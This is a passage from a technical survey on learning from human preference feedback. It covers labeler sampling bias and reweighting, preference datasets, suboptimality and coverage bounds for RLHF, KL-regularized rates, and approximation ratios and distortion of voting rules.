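| | Utility in group 1 | Utility in group 2 | Labelers' average (50/50) | Population average (70/30) |
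|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Action b | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Action b has the higher average welfare among the labelers, but a has the higher average in the population, so choosing b lowers the population's average welfare by 0.03. The two actions tie when group 1 makes up two thirds of the people, so any labeler pool with a smaller share of group 1 leads to the wrong choice.

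Adding labelers from the same source makes the mistake more likely. Suppose everyone in a group has the same utilities and each labeler is equally likely to come from either group. Ten labelers will favor a only if at least seven come from group 1, which happens 17% of the time. A thousand labelers will almost never favor a. If the developer samples the population at random instead, the chance of choosing a rises from 65% with ten labelers to 99% with a thousand.

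The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave a general formula for this kind of error. If k people out of a population of N take part, then

sample average − population average = c · σ · √((N − k)/k).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and c is the correlation between that quantity and taking part. With 10,000 labelers from a population of a million, a correlation of only 0.05 produces an error of half a standard deviation, which is the typical error of a random sample of four people.

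*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys that covered COVID-19 vaccination, a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week and a US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 14. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a vaccination survey in India with about 25,000 respondents a week was as accurate as a random sample of two people, while a more carefully designed survey with about 2,700 respondents was as accurate as a random sample of nine.

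In both cases, researchers could measure the error because official vaccination records existed. No such records exist for people's preferences between chatbot answers, so a developer with a similarly biased pool of labelers might never notice the bias.

### Reweighting

If the developer knows each labeler's group and the groups' shares of the population, they can correct the sample with post-stratification, a method from survey statistics. Each labeler gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, the weights are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for group 1 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for group 2. The weighted averages are 0.55 for a and 0.52 for b, the same as in the population. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes copying each annotator's data in proportion to these weights, so that ordinary training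 code can use the result.

Unequal weights make the average noisier. In the example the effect is small, since 1,000 weighted labelers provide about as much information as 862 unweighted ones. But if group 2 supplied only ten of the 1,000 labelers, each of the ten would need a weight of 30, and the whole sample would provide only about as much information as 105 unweighted labelers. Weighting cannot correct for a group that supplies no labelers.

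Reweighting also fails if labelers differ from other members of their own group. Suppose the people in group 1 who take labeling jobs value a at 0.6, while group 1 as a whole values it at 0.7. The weighted average for a is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, which is below b's 0.52, so the learner picks b again. Weighting by more traits may reduce this problem, but only for traits that the developer has recorded and that the census or a similar source covers, which usually excludes willingness to rate chatbots for pay.

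W_pop also requires averaging people's rewards with these weights. Applying the weights to pooled comparisons instead, and fitting a single reward, still treats disagreement as noise.

### Many labelers or many comparisons each

A developer with a fixed budget can ask many people a little or a few people a lot. The case for many people is clearest when labelers rate an action directly. If people's true utilities have standard deviation σ, each rating adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, and k labelers give n ratings each, the variance of the overall average is

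σ²/k + τ²/(kn).

For a fixed total number of ratings, kn, the second term is constant and the first falls as k rises, so it is best to ask each person once. Suppose σ is 0.2, τ is 0.4 and the budget is 10,000 ratings. The standard error is about 0.004 if 10,000 people give one rating each, but about 0.020 if 100 people give 100 each, because the developer learns nothing about anyone else by asking the same 100 people again.

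Research on evaluating AI systems supports using more raters than is common. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven real datasets to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between test items and raters per item. Collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons of two models more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for the fact that the same rater behaves similarly across items. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one of the accuracy measures on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of conversations.

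The case for fewer labelers is that learning a separate reward function takes many comparisons from the same person. A single comparison also reveals little about how strongly someone cares, so averaging people's choices is not the same as averaging their utilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeler's weights separately, and their guarantee limits the welfare loss to roughly

√(d/k) + κ · k · √(d/n),

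where d is the number of features, n is now the number of comparisons per labeler and κ reflects how informative the comparisons are. With a fixed total kn, extra labelers reduce the first term and increase the second. If we ignore κ and other constants, the terms balance when k is the fourth root of the total. For 10,000 comparisons, that means ten labelers with 1,000 comparisons each. This is a property of an upper bound for one method, so it would be a mistake to use it as a hiring plan. Methods that share information between labelers, such as that of Zhong and colleagues, need fewer comparisons from each.

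### Who the labelers are

Some developers rely on very small groups. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports using fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, over about nine months. Even if 20 people were a random sample, ε would be 0.46 with 100 actions, so the bound on the loss would be 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Public datasets have grown larger and more varied. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compares it with PRISM and with HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic. The last column of the table gives ε for 100 actions and δ = 0.05, on the false assumption that the annotators are a random sample and their utilities are known.

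| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per annotator | ε if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | About 1,470 (mean) | 0.19 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | 0.053 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | 0.034 |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They aimed for 300 people in each of the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, they ran 33 national studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people, which made the sample more diverse but not proportional to the world's population. All participants spoke English, and about 65% were White.

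Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid calling this subset "representative". They reserve the word for a separate survey of 15,000 people, which also matched each country's population on education and region.

### How much the choice of labelers matters

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of labelers affects other people's welfare. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants, picked whichever of 21 language models the group rated highest on average, and then calculated how the wider population, or a part of it, rated that model. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.

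Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model with lower average welfare. In the US data, groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 White people, however, appeared to choose slightly better models for the population on average than census-matched groups of the same size, though their choices left non-White people worse off. This could be chance, or it could be that members of a majority agree more with each other, which would make a sample of them less noisy. Either way, matching a small sample to the census doesn't guarantee higher average welfare.

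The experiment is limited because Kirk and colleagues chose among existing models instead of training new ones. They warn that their samples are too small to be representative on traits they didn't observe, and that they cannot separate differences in taste from differences in what people talked about. They also drew the decision-makers from the same few hundred people whose welfare they measured, which probably makes the larger groups look better than they would with a separate test population.

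The topics matter because utility is averaged over contexts, so it depends on what people ask about as well as which responses they prefer. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. A developer could therefore recruit a representative group of labelers but still train on prompts that don't reflect what the population asks about.

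A larger study points to age as an important trait. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models in conversation, and reweighted the results to census data. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall, so young labelers alone would have picked a different winner in the US. It is unclear how much that would reduce welfare, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could change places without much difference in utility.

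Reward models trained on one set of people also have to predict the choices of others. *PEBS* trained a model on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 different participants. The model predicted 64% of their choices correctly. Both groups came from PRISM, so this figure doesn't show how well the model would predict the choices of people who never sign up for such studies.

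Quality control can change the sample too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed very inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. This flipped the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers see the inconsistent answers as largely noise that developers mistake for values. But if inconsistent annotators also have different preferences from the rest, removing them makes the pool less representative. Choosing between the filtered and unfiltered averages then requires some idea of whether the noise or the loss of representativeness is the larger problem.

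Even a perfect sample of labelers is of limited use if the responses they compare are too similar. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidates independently, only 15% of the sets contained a response reflecting traditional values. With so few such responses to choose from, the weight that people give to tradition is nearly impossible to learn, whoever the labelers are. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment.

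### Choosing whose feedback to buy

Developers can also use AI models to predict people's choices and pay for human labels only where they are most useful. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a labeling budget among people. They define a person's "supervision utility" as one minus the average squared error of the training labels for that person's choices. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, estimates these errors by comparing the predictions of a small model with those of three larger ones. It then repeatedly buys the label that it estimates will most increase overall welfare, defined as a weighted power mean of the supervision utilities.

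With p = 1 and equal weights, the method maximizes average accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that this can leave one group with very inaccurate labels even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's needs. Their main alternative uses p = −5 and doubles the weights of a target group. With p = −5, if two people have equal weights, the same small improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for the one whose supervision utility is 0.7 as for the one at 0.8.

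With this second setting, the experiments took labels for 20% of the comparisons from simulated personas with synthetic preferences and used AI predictions for the rest. The trained policies recovered 75–86% of the gap in average predictive performance between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. They also did better than policies trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. Real labelers may be harder to predict than these personas, and some may not answer, whereas the experiments could look up any label in the dataset.

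Estimating average welfare also doesn't require accurate labels for each person. If the AI overestimates how much some people like an action and underestimates it equally for others, the errors cancel in the mean. They don't cancel if the AI makes the same mistake about most members of a group, for example by assuming that older users want what younger users want. The AI labels then distort the average just as a biased sample of people would. Human labels are most valuable where the AI's errors are all overestimates or all underestimates.

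## Suboptimality as the welfare a policy loses

The suboptimality of a policy π is the average welfare that labelers lose because the learner chose π instead of the best policy:

SubOpt(π) = W(π*) − W(π).

Here π* is the policy with the highest average welfare among those allowed. In the example of two labelers who each care about a single feature, always giving response a has an average welfare of 1/2 and always giving b has 3/8, so the suboptimality of always giving b is 1/8. Some labelers can gain from a suboptimal policy. Labeler 1 gets 3/4 from b instead of 1/2 from a, a gain of 1/4, while labeler 2 gets 0 instead of 1/2, a loss of 1/2. The average change is a loss of 1/8.

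Kleine Buening and colleagues take this measure from reinforcement learning. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use it in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* to judge offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Their setting has one reward function, which W replaces here. No method can be sure of finding π* from finite data, so theorists ask how fast the suboptimality falls as the number of comparisons, n, grows. They often state this as a sample complexity, the number of comparisons that guarantees a suboptimality of at most ε with high probability. If the suboptimality falls in proportion to 1/√n, the sample complexity grows in proportion to 1/ε².

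Throughout this section, labelers answer honestly and the learner knows who made each comparison.

### The final policy and the losses along the way

Suboptimality depends only on the learner's final policy. In online learning, where a system keeps acting and receiving feedback, theorists usually also count the losses during learning. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the regret over T rounds as the sum of the suboptimalities of the T policies used. A learner that loses 0.1 in each of the first 100 rounds and nothing in the next 900 has a regret of 10, but its final policy has a suboptimality of 0.

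The bandit literature calls the loss from the final choice "simple regret". *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) explains that earlier poor choices do not add to it, so a learner can explore freely. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) prove in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that the smaller the cumulative regret, which is the total loss over all choices, the larger the lower bound on simple regret. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states that simple regret is at least exp(−C·R), where R is the cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. If R grows like log n over n rounds, simple regret can fall no faster than some power of 1/n. A method that explores in phases and drops the weakest action after each one can make simple regret fall exponentially.

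Suboptimality is the natural measure when paid labelers compare responses before a model's release, because a bad response shown to a labeler does not harm the eventual users. If a company learns from its users while serving them, every bad response lowers their welfare, so cumulative regret is more appropriate.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Let Ŵ(π) be the learner's estimate of a policy's average welfare, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. Adding and subtracting the estimates for π* and π̂ gives

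SubOpt(π̂) = [W(π*) − Ŵ(π*)] + [Ŵ(π*) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy. The second is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The third is the amount by which the learner overestimates the policy it chose. Suppose there are two responses, and few of the comparisons involve b:

| | True welfare | Estimate | Margin of error | Estimate minus margin |
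|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Response b | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate chooses b and loses 0.30. The three brackets are 0.02, −0.12 and 0.40, so nearly all the loss comes from overestimating b. This is typical, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate. Jin and colleagues call the third bracket "spurious correlation", because a poor option happened to look good in the data.

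The remedy is pessimism, which means ranking policies by the lower end of their margins of error. Let Ê(π) be the plain estimate and m(π) its margin, and suppose that with high probability the true welfare of every policy is within its margin. The pessimistic estimate is Ŵ(π) = Ê(π) − m(π). It never exceeds W(π), so the third bracket cannot be positive either. Only the error on π* remains:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ W(π*) − Ŵ(π*) = [W(π*) − Ê(π*)] + m(π*) ≤ 2m(π*).

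In the example, the pessimistic learner compares 0.53 with 0.20, picks a and loses no welfare. It doesn't matter how poorly the data cover bad responses, as long as they cover the best policy well.

Pessimism can also lead to the wrong choice. If b's true welfare were 0.90, which is within its margin, the same learner would still pick a and lose 0.30. Jin and colleagues call this error "intrinsic uncertainty" and prove that no method can eliminate it. But the argument above holds for any policy π, not just π*, so the learned policy's welfare is at most 2m(π) below that of π. A pessimistic learner therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, even if it misses the best policy overall.

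Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy based on the plain maximum-likelihood fit has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every dataset size n above one, while the pessimistic policy's expected suboptimality shrinks like 1/√n. The first policy's suboptimality can stay that high only if data on some action remain scarce as the dataset grows, because otherwise the plain estimates would converge to the true values.

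The second bracket is harmless only if the learner finds the policy with the highest estimate, and in practice training takes a limited number of gradient steps. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) includes this shortfall in its bound. After T steps, the corresponding term is of order T^(−1/4) for ordinary gradient ascent and T^(−1/8) for the stochastic version, so halving it takes 16 or 256 times as many steps, respectively. These are upper bounds, and actual training may converge much faster. The analysis also gives the learner the true rewards, so it covers optimization and a limited supply of prompts, but not learning from comparisons.

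### Coverage

With linear rewards, the margin of error has an explicit formula. Take one labeler with true weights θ and estimated weights θ̂. Let x_j be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison j, and let

Q = (1/n) Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ

be the data covariance, a matrix that records how much the compared responses differ in each direction. If v is the policy's mean feature vector, E[φ(s,a)], the error in its estimated value is ⟨θ̂ − θ, v⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

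|⟨θ̂ − θ, v⟩| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Q (θ̂ − θ)) · √(vᵀ Q⁻¹ v).

The first factor is the estimation error, which is the same for all policies. The second is the policy's coverage norm, and a high value means poor coverage.

Suppose π* has mean features of 0 for detail and 1 for warmth, and differences in detail are uncorrelated with differences in warmth. If the two responses in each pair differ by 0.5 in warmth, in either direction, the variance of the warmth differences is 0.25 and the coverage norm is 1/√0.25 = 2. If they differ by 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the norm is 10. The same guarantee requires 25 times as many comparisons when the difference is 0.1 as when it is 0.5.

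Coverage depends on how much the responses within each pair differ. As Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, a dataset can therefore include every possible response and still have poor coverage.

The formula above can also make coverage look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two actions, whose feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both actions, so its weight cannot be estimated from comparisons, and the first action's coverage norm is infinite. But that weight adds the same amount to both actions, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Subtracting a reference vector, here (1, 0), from both feature vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the norm falls to 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

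A developer who does not know π* cannot calculate its coverage norm, but can calculate the margin of every candidate policy and compare the highest upper estimate with the chosen policy's lower estimate. In the table, the upper estimate for b is 1.20 and the lower estimate for a is 0.53, so choosing a loses at most 0.67. This bound is far above the true loss of zero, but calculating it does not require knowing the best policy.

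### How fast the loss shrinks

For one labeler, Zhu and colleagues bound the estimation error and combine it with coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy satisfies

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ constant · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · (coverage norm of π*).

The loss is thus of order √(d/n) times the coverage norm, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. A matching lower bound has also been proved. For any limit Λ ≥ 2 on the coverage norm, more than six features and enough data, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, so no algorithm can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

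For language models, this bound can be large even with many comparisons. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. With that many features, a coverage norm of 2 and the 169,352 comparisons in HH, the bound without its constant and δ is 0.31, on a scale where a gap of one unit means a 73% preference. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million comparisons. The omitted constant can also be large, since in Latham and Moharrami's version it includes a factor of 2 + e^g + e^(−g), where g is the largest possible gap between two rewards. This factor is about 5 when g is 1 and 150 when g is 5. It grows because a labeler who nearly always picks the same response reveals little about how much better it is.

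The bound extends to average welfare because the error in W is the mean of the individual labelers' errors. The loss is therefore at most twice the mean of their margins at π*. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the mean, so the actual loss may be well below this bound. The loss to the whole population can exceed the labelers' loss by up to 2ε, where ε is the sampling error of a random group of labelers.

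In the method of Zhong and colleagues, which assumes q patterns shared by all parties, the bound for k parties with n comparisons each is of order

C* · √((q² + d·q²·log(d)/k + log(k/δ))/n),

where C* is the coverage norm for the party whose data cover π* worst. With 4,096 features, five patterns and δ = 0.05, the expression in the inner brackets is about 890 for 1,000 parties, compared with about 4,100 when the learner fits each party separately. But below about 210 parties it exceeds 4,100, so if the constants are similar, sharing improves the guarantee only when there are many parties. Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C*·√(q/n). Even with unlimited parties, this leaves a gap of √q between what their method guarantees and what might be possible.

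The same rate holds for average welfare, Nash welfare and the minimum, each measured against its own best policy. The error in the average or the minimum is no larger than the largest error in any party's value. The geometric mean can magnify errors when some values are close to zero, which is one reason Zhong and colleagues add a constant to keep all rewards positive. The magnification is at most 4/2 = 2 when values lie between 2 and 4, but it can be as large as 21 when they lie between 0.1 and 2.1.

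A small average loss can also include a large loss to a few people. If 10% of labelers lose one unit each and the rest lose nothing, the suboptimality is only 0.1. Latham and Moharrami therefore maximize one group's expected reward, with a KL penalty, while requiring a minimum for a second, protected group. They use the protected group's margin of error to certify that a policy meets this minimum. The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so the protected group may still do badly on particular prompts. The minimum also needs a meaningful zero point, unless the developer sets it relative to the reference policy.

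### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that the loss can fall in proportion to 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. They measure the loss in the KL-penalized objective, with penalty strength λ, instead of in welfare. This objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the rewards causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. An error of order 1/√n therefore causes a loss of only about 1/n.

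Wu and colleagues achieve this rate without pessimism, simply by optimizing the fitted reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^η of its reference probability, where η = 1/λ. The policy therefore cannot put all its weight on a rare response that looks good by luck. The number of comparisons they require is

6η·e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε,

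where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor before C is about 120 for η = 1 but 1.8 million for η = 5. At η = 1, however, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was before alignment. The guarantee is cheapest when the policy can hardly change.

Pessimistic methods can avoid the exponential factor. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the number of samples they need grows only polynomially with η, and the data have to cover only the optimal policy. An early 1/n result for offline data required coverage of all policies, which *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) calls a strong assumption.

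The exponential factor is larger in problems with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyzes a method that learns the long-run value of each action from observed rewards. Without pessimism, its sample complexity bound contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)) for H steps, which is about 163,000 for η = 1 and three steps. The bound with pessimism has no such factor. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the method needs that much more data without pessimism. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary when the temperature, meaning the weight on the KL penalty, is large.

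These rates do not carry over directly to average welfare. Suppose two responses are worth 1 and 0 to everyone, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and λ = 1. The best policy under the penalized objective gives the better response 73% of the time. Its penalized suboptimality is zero, but its average welfare is 0.27 below the maximum, and no amount of data will change that. In general,

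W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ (penalized suboptimality of π̂) + λ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

This inequality guarantees a welfare loss of order ε only if λ shrinks in proportion to ε, which makes η grow like 1/ε. The pessimistic Q-learning bound, apart from its coverage term, is proportional to η/ε, so it becomes proportional to 1/ε², the same as the ordinary rate. The faster rate is an improvement for developers who want to stay near the reference policy anyway, but it doesn't improve the guarantee on average welfare.

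### Learning each labeler's reward from that labeler's data

The bounds for several labelers assume that the learner can estimate each person's reward from that person's comparisons. Park and colleagues call this one of the two main difficulties of learning from diverse people, because one person's data may not be rich enough. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons (n). With 4,096 features (d), √(d/n) is about 15, which is too large to be a useful bound on the loss.

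Sharing patterns across labelers helps less than the formula of Zhong and colleagues suggests, because their theorem applies only when each party supplies many more comparisons than there are features. That may be realistic for a party of thousands of people, but not for individuals. Their simulation used 24 features and at least 150 comparisons per party. Models fitted separately to each party became more accurate with more data but remained less accurate than models fitted jointly.

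In Park and colleagues' analysis, the error in the shared patterns shrinks with the total number of comparisons from everybody, but the error in one person's use of those patterns shrinks only with that person's own comparisons. Even if the learner knew five shared patterns exactly, the term for this individual error would be √(5/19), or about 0.5, for a person with 19 comparisons, and about 0.27 for a typical Community Alignment annotator with 67, before multiplying by the coverage norm and the constant.

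More comparisons per person would reduce these figures only if the features and patterns can represent what each person wants. Latham and Moharrami warn that when the reward model is wrong, the resulting error may remain even with more data.

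## The approximation ratio as the share of welfare a policy keeps

Losing 1/8 of a unit of welfare is a small matter if the best policy is worth 10 and a large one if it is worth 1/4. The approximation ratio expresses a policy's average welfare as a share of the best achievable:

α(π) = W(π)/W(π*).

For the two labelers who each care about a single feature, the policy that always gives response b has a ratio of (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4, so it keeps 75% of the available welfare. The best policy has a ratio of 1, and no policy can exceed 1 as long as W* is positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the ratio as a secondary metric, mainly to describe what a method achieves with plenty of data.

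### One case and every case

The figure of 75% describes one policy and one set of reward functions. Theorists more often want a guarantee for a whole method: a number α such that the method's policy keeps at least that share of the best welfare, whatever people's utilities turn out to be. They usually state the guarantee upside down, as distortion:

distortion = the highest possible value of W*/W(π), over all the utilities people might have.

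A guarantee of α = 0.4 is equivalent to a distortion of 2.5, because distortion is the reciprocal of α. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and an unbounded distortion means that the method can lose almost all of the welfare. Some papers report the share itself instead of its reciprocal. For example, *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) guarantees a share of at least order m^(−3/4) when there are m options.

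The worst case depends on what we hold fixed. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) defines distortion at three levels. If we know everyone's utilities, a policy's distortion is 1/α(π). If we know only how people rank the options, it is the largest value of 1/α(π) over all utilities that fit those rankings. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst case over all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 100 may therefore pick the best option in nearly every election, because the figure only means that the rule always keeps at least 1% of the maximum welfare.

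### From slow computations to missing information

The ratio comes from the theory of approximation algorithms, which deals with problems whose best solution would take too long to compute. For a minimization problem, an algorithm with a ratio of 2 always finds a solution whose value is at most twice the minimum.

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein applied the same idea to voting and introduced the term "distortion", as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) recount in their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. The difficulty here is that voters submit only rankings. Anyone who knew their utilities could simply add them up.

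In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz used the ratio to measure how much worse the outcome gets when a method must keep people honest without paying them. Suppose a town wants to place a library on a street so that the longest walk is as short as possible. The best place is halfway between the two outermost residents, but either of them can move the library closer by giving a false address. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that if no resident can ever gain by lying, no deterministic method can guarantee a longest walk of less than twice the minimum.

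Results about voting carry over to policies with a single prompt. Options correspond to responses, and voters correspond to labelers. A deterministic rule, which always picks one winner, corresponds to a policy that always gives the same response, and a randomized rule corresponds to a policy that randomizes over responses. A ranking contains the same information as error-free comparisons of every pair.

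### Two voters with opposite rankings

Suppose each voter's utilities sum to 1. Voter 1 cares only about x, while voter 2 is almost indifferent but slightly prefers y.

| | Utility of x | Utility of y |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.255 |

Picking y keeps only 34% of the best welfare, and the share falls toward 1/3 as voter 2 approaches indifference. For a rule that uses only the rankings, picking x carries the same risk. The voters rank the options in opposite orders, so voter 1 might be the nearly indifferent one and voter 2 might care only about y. Every deterministic rule of this kind therefore has a distortion of at least 3, even with two options.

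Majority rule never does worse than that. Because each voter's utilities sum to 1, W(x) + W(y) = 1. If a share s of the voters prefers x, each of them values x at 1/2 or more, so W(x) is at least s/2 and W(y) is at most 1 − s/2. The loss factor from choosing x is then at most

(1 − s/2)/(s/2) = 2/s − 1,

which is 3 when the vote is tied and falls as the majority grows.

A coin flip does better in a tie. Its expected welfare is always 1/2, and the better option's welfare is at most 3/4, so the coin flip keeps at least two thirds of it. Randomizing protects against the worst case because no single choice of utilities is bad for both x and y.

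### Why utilities need a zero point and a common scale

The approximation ratio is meaningful only if rewards have a fixed zero point. In the example of responses a and b, adding 10 to all rewards raises the ratio for b from 75% to 99%, although nobody's choices would change. Subtracting 1 instead makes both averages negative and gives b a ratio of 125%, as if it were better than the best response. Work on distortion therefore assumes that utilities are never negative and that zero means an option is worth nothing to the voter.

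A common scale for utilities matters just as much. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example with 100 voters split evenly between a and b. Supporters of a value it at 1 and b at 0, while supporters of b value it at 100 and a at 0. If a wins, the voters keep 1% of the welfare they could have had, and raising the value that b's supporters place on b makes this share as small as we like. Without some limit on utilities, every deterministic rule therefore has unbounded distortion.

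A randomized rule can still guarantee a share of the best welfare. Picking one of m options uniformly at random keeps at least 1/m of it in expectation, because the best option is chosen with probability 1/m. No rule can guarantee more, because when m voters each have a different favorite, the rule must give some favorite a probability of at most 1/m, and that option's supporter may be the only voter with much at stake.

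Theorists get better guarantees by normalizing utilities in one of two ways. The unit-sum assumption makes each voter's utilities add up to 1, while the unit-range assumption makes them run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. If a person likes 50 out of 100 responses equally and has no use for the others, each liked response is worth 1/50 under unit-sum and 1 under unit-range. Unit-sum is especially awkward for language models, because adding a near-copy of someone's favorite response halves the value of the original.

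Flanigan and colleagues doubt that voters or elections reliably satisfy such assumptions, since a small group may have far more at stake than everyone else. They instead change the model of how people vote. Each voter gives weight γ to the average utility of an option and weight 1 − γ to their own. In the example with 100 voters, the average utility is 0.5 for a and 50 for b, so a's supporters vote for b once γ exceeds about 2%. If every voter has at least some fixed positive γ, then Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority contests, has a distortion that does not grow with the number of options, even without normalization.

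A developer could try to produce this effect by asking labelers to consider other users. But the labelers' choices would then depend partly on their guesses about other people, making the choices weaker evidence of the labelers' own utilities.

### What rules can guarantee with many options

With unit-sum utilities and m options, the best deterministic rules have a distortion of order m². Caragiannis and Procaccia showed that plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, achieves this. The winner must be the favorite of at least 1/m of the voters. Each voter's utilities sum to 1, so a favorite is worth at least 1/m to its supporter. The winner's average welfare is therefore at least 1/m², and no option's can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m².

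No deterministic rule can do much better, as a construction in the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues shows. With ten options, eight are each the favorite of one eighth of the voters. Of the remaining two, x is the second choice of half the voters and y of the other half.

- If the rule elects one of the eight favorites, its supporters may be indifferent among all ten options, and nobody else may value it at all. Its average welfare is then 1/8 × 1/10 = 1/80. Suppose its supporters rank y second. The voters who rank x second may value x as much as their favorite, at 1/2, which makes x worth at least 1/4.
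- If the rule elects y, everyone who ranks y second may care only about their favorite, so y may be worth nothing while x is again worth 1/4. The same argument applies with x and y exchanged.

A deterministic rule can therefore guarantee at most 5% of the best welfare with ten options.

The second case also explains why the Borda count has unbounded distortion. Borda gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0. Consider three equal groups of voters with these rankings:

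| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | x | y | z | w |
| Group 2 | z | y | w | x |
| Group 3 | w | y | x | z |

Counting one voter from each group, y gets 6 points and the others get 4 each, so y wins. But if everyone cares only about their favorite, y has an average welfare of 0, while each of the others has 1/3. A voter's first choice always has a utility of at least 1/m, but their second choice can have a utility of 0. Copeland's rule fails in the same way, because y beats each of the others two to one.

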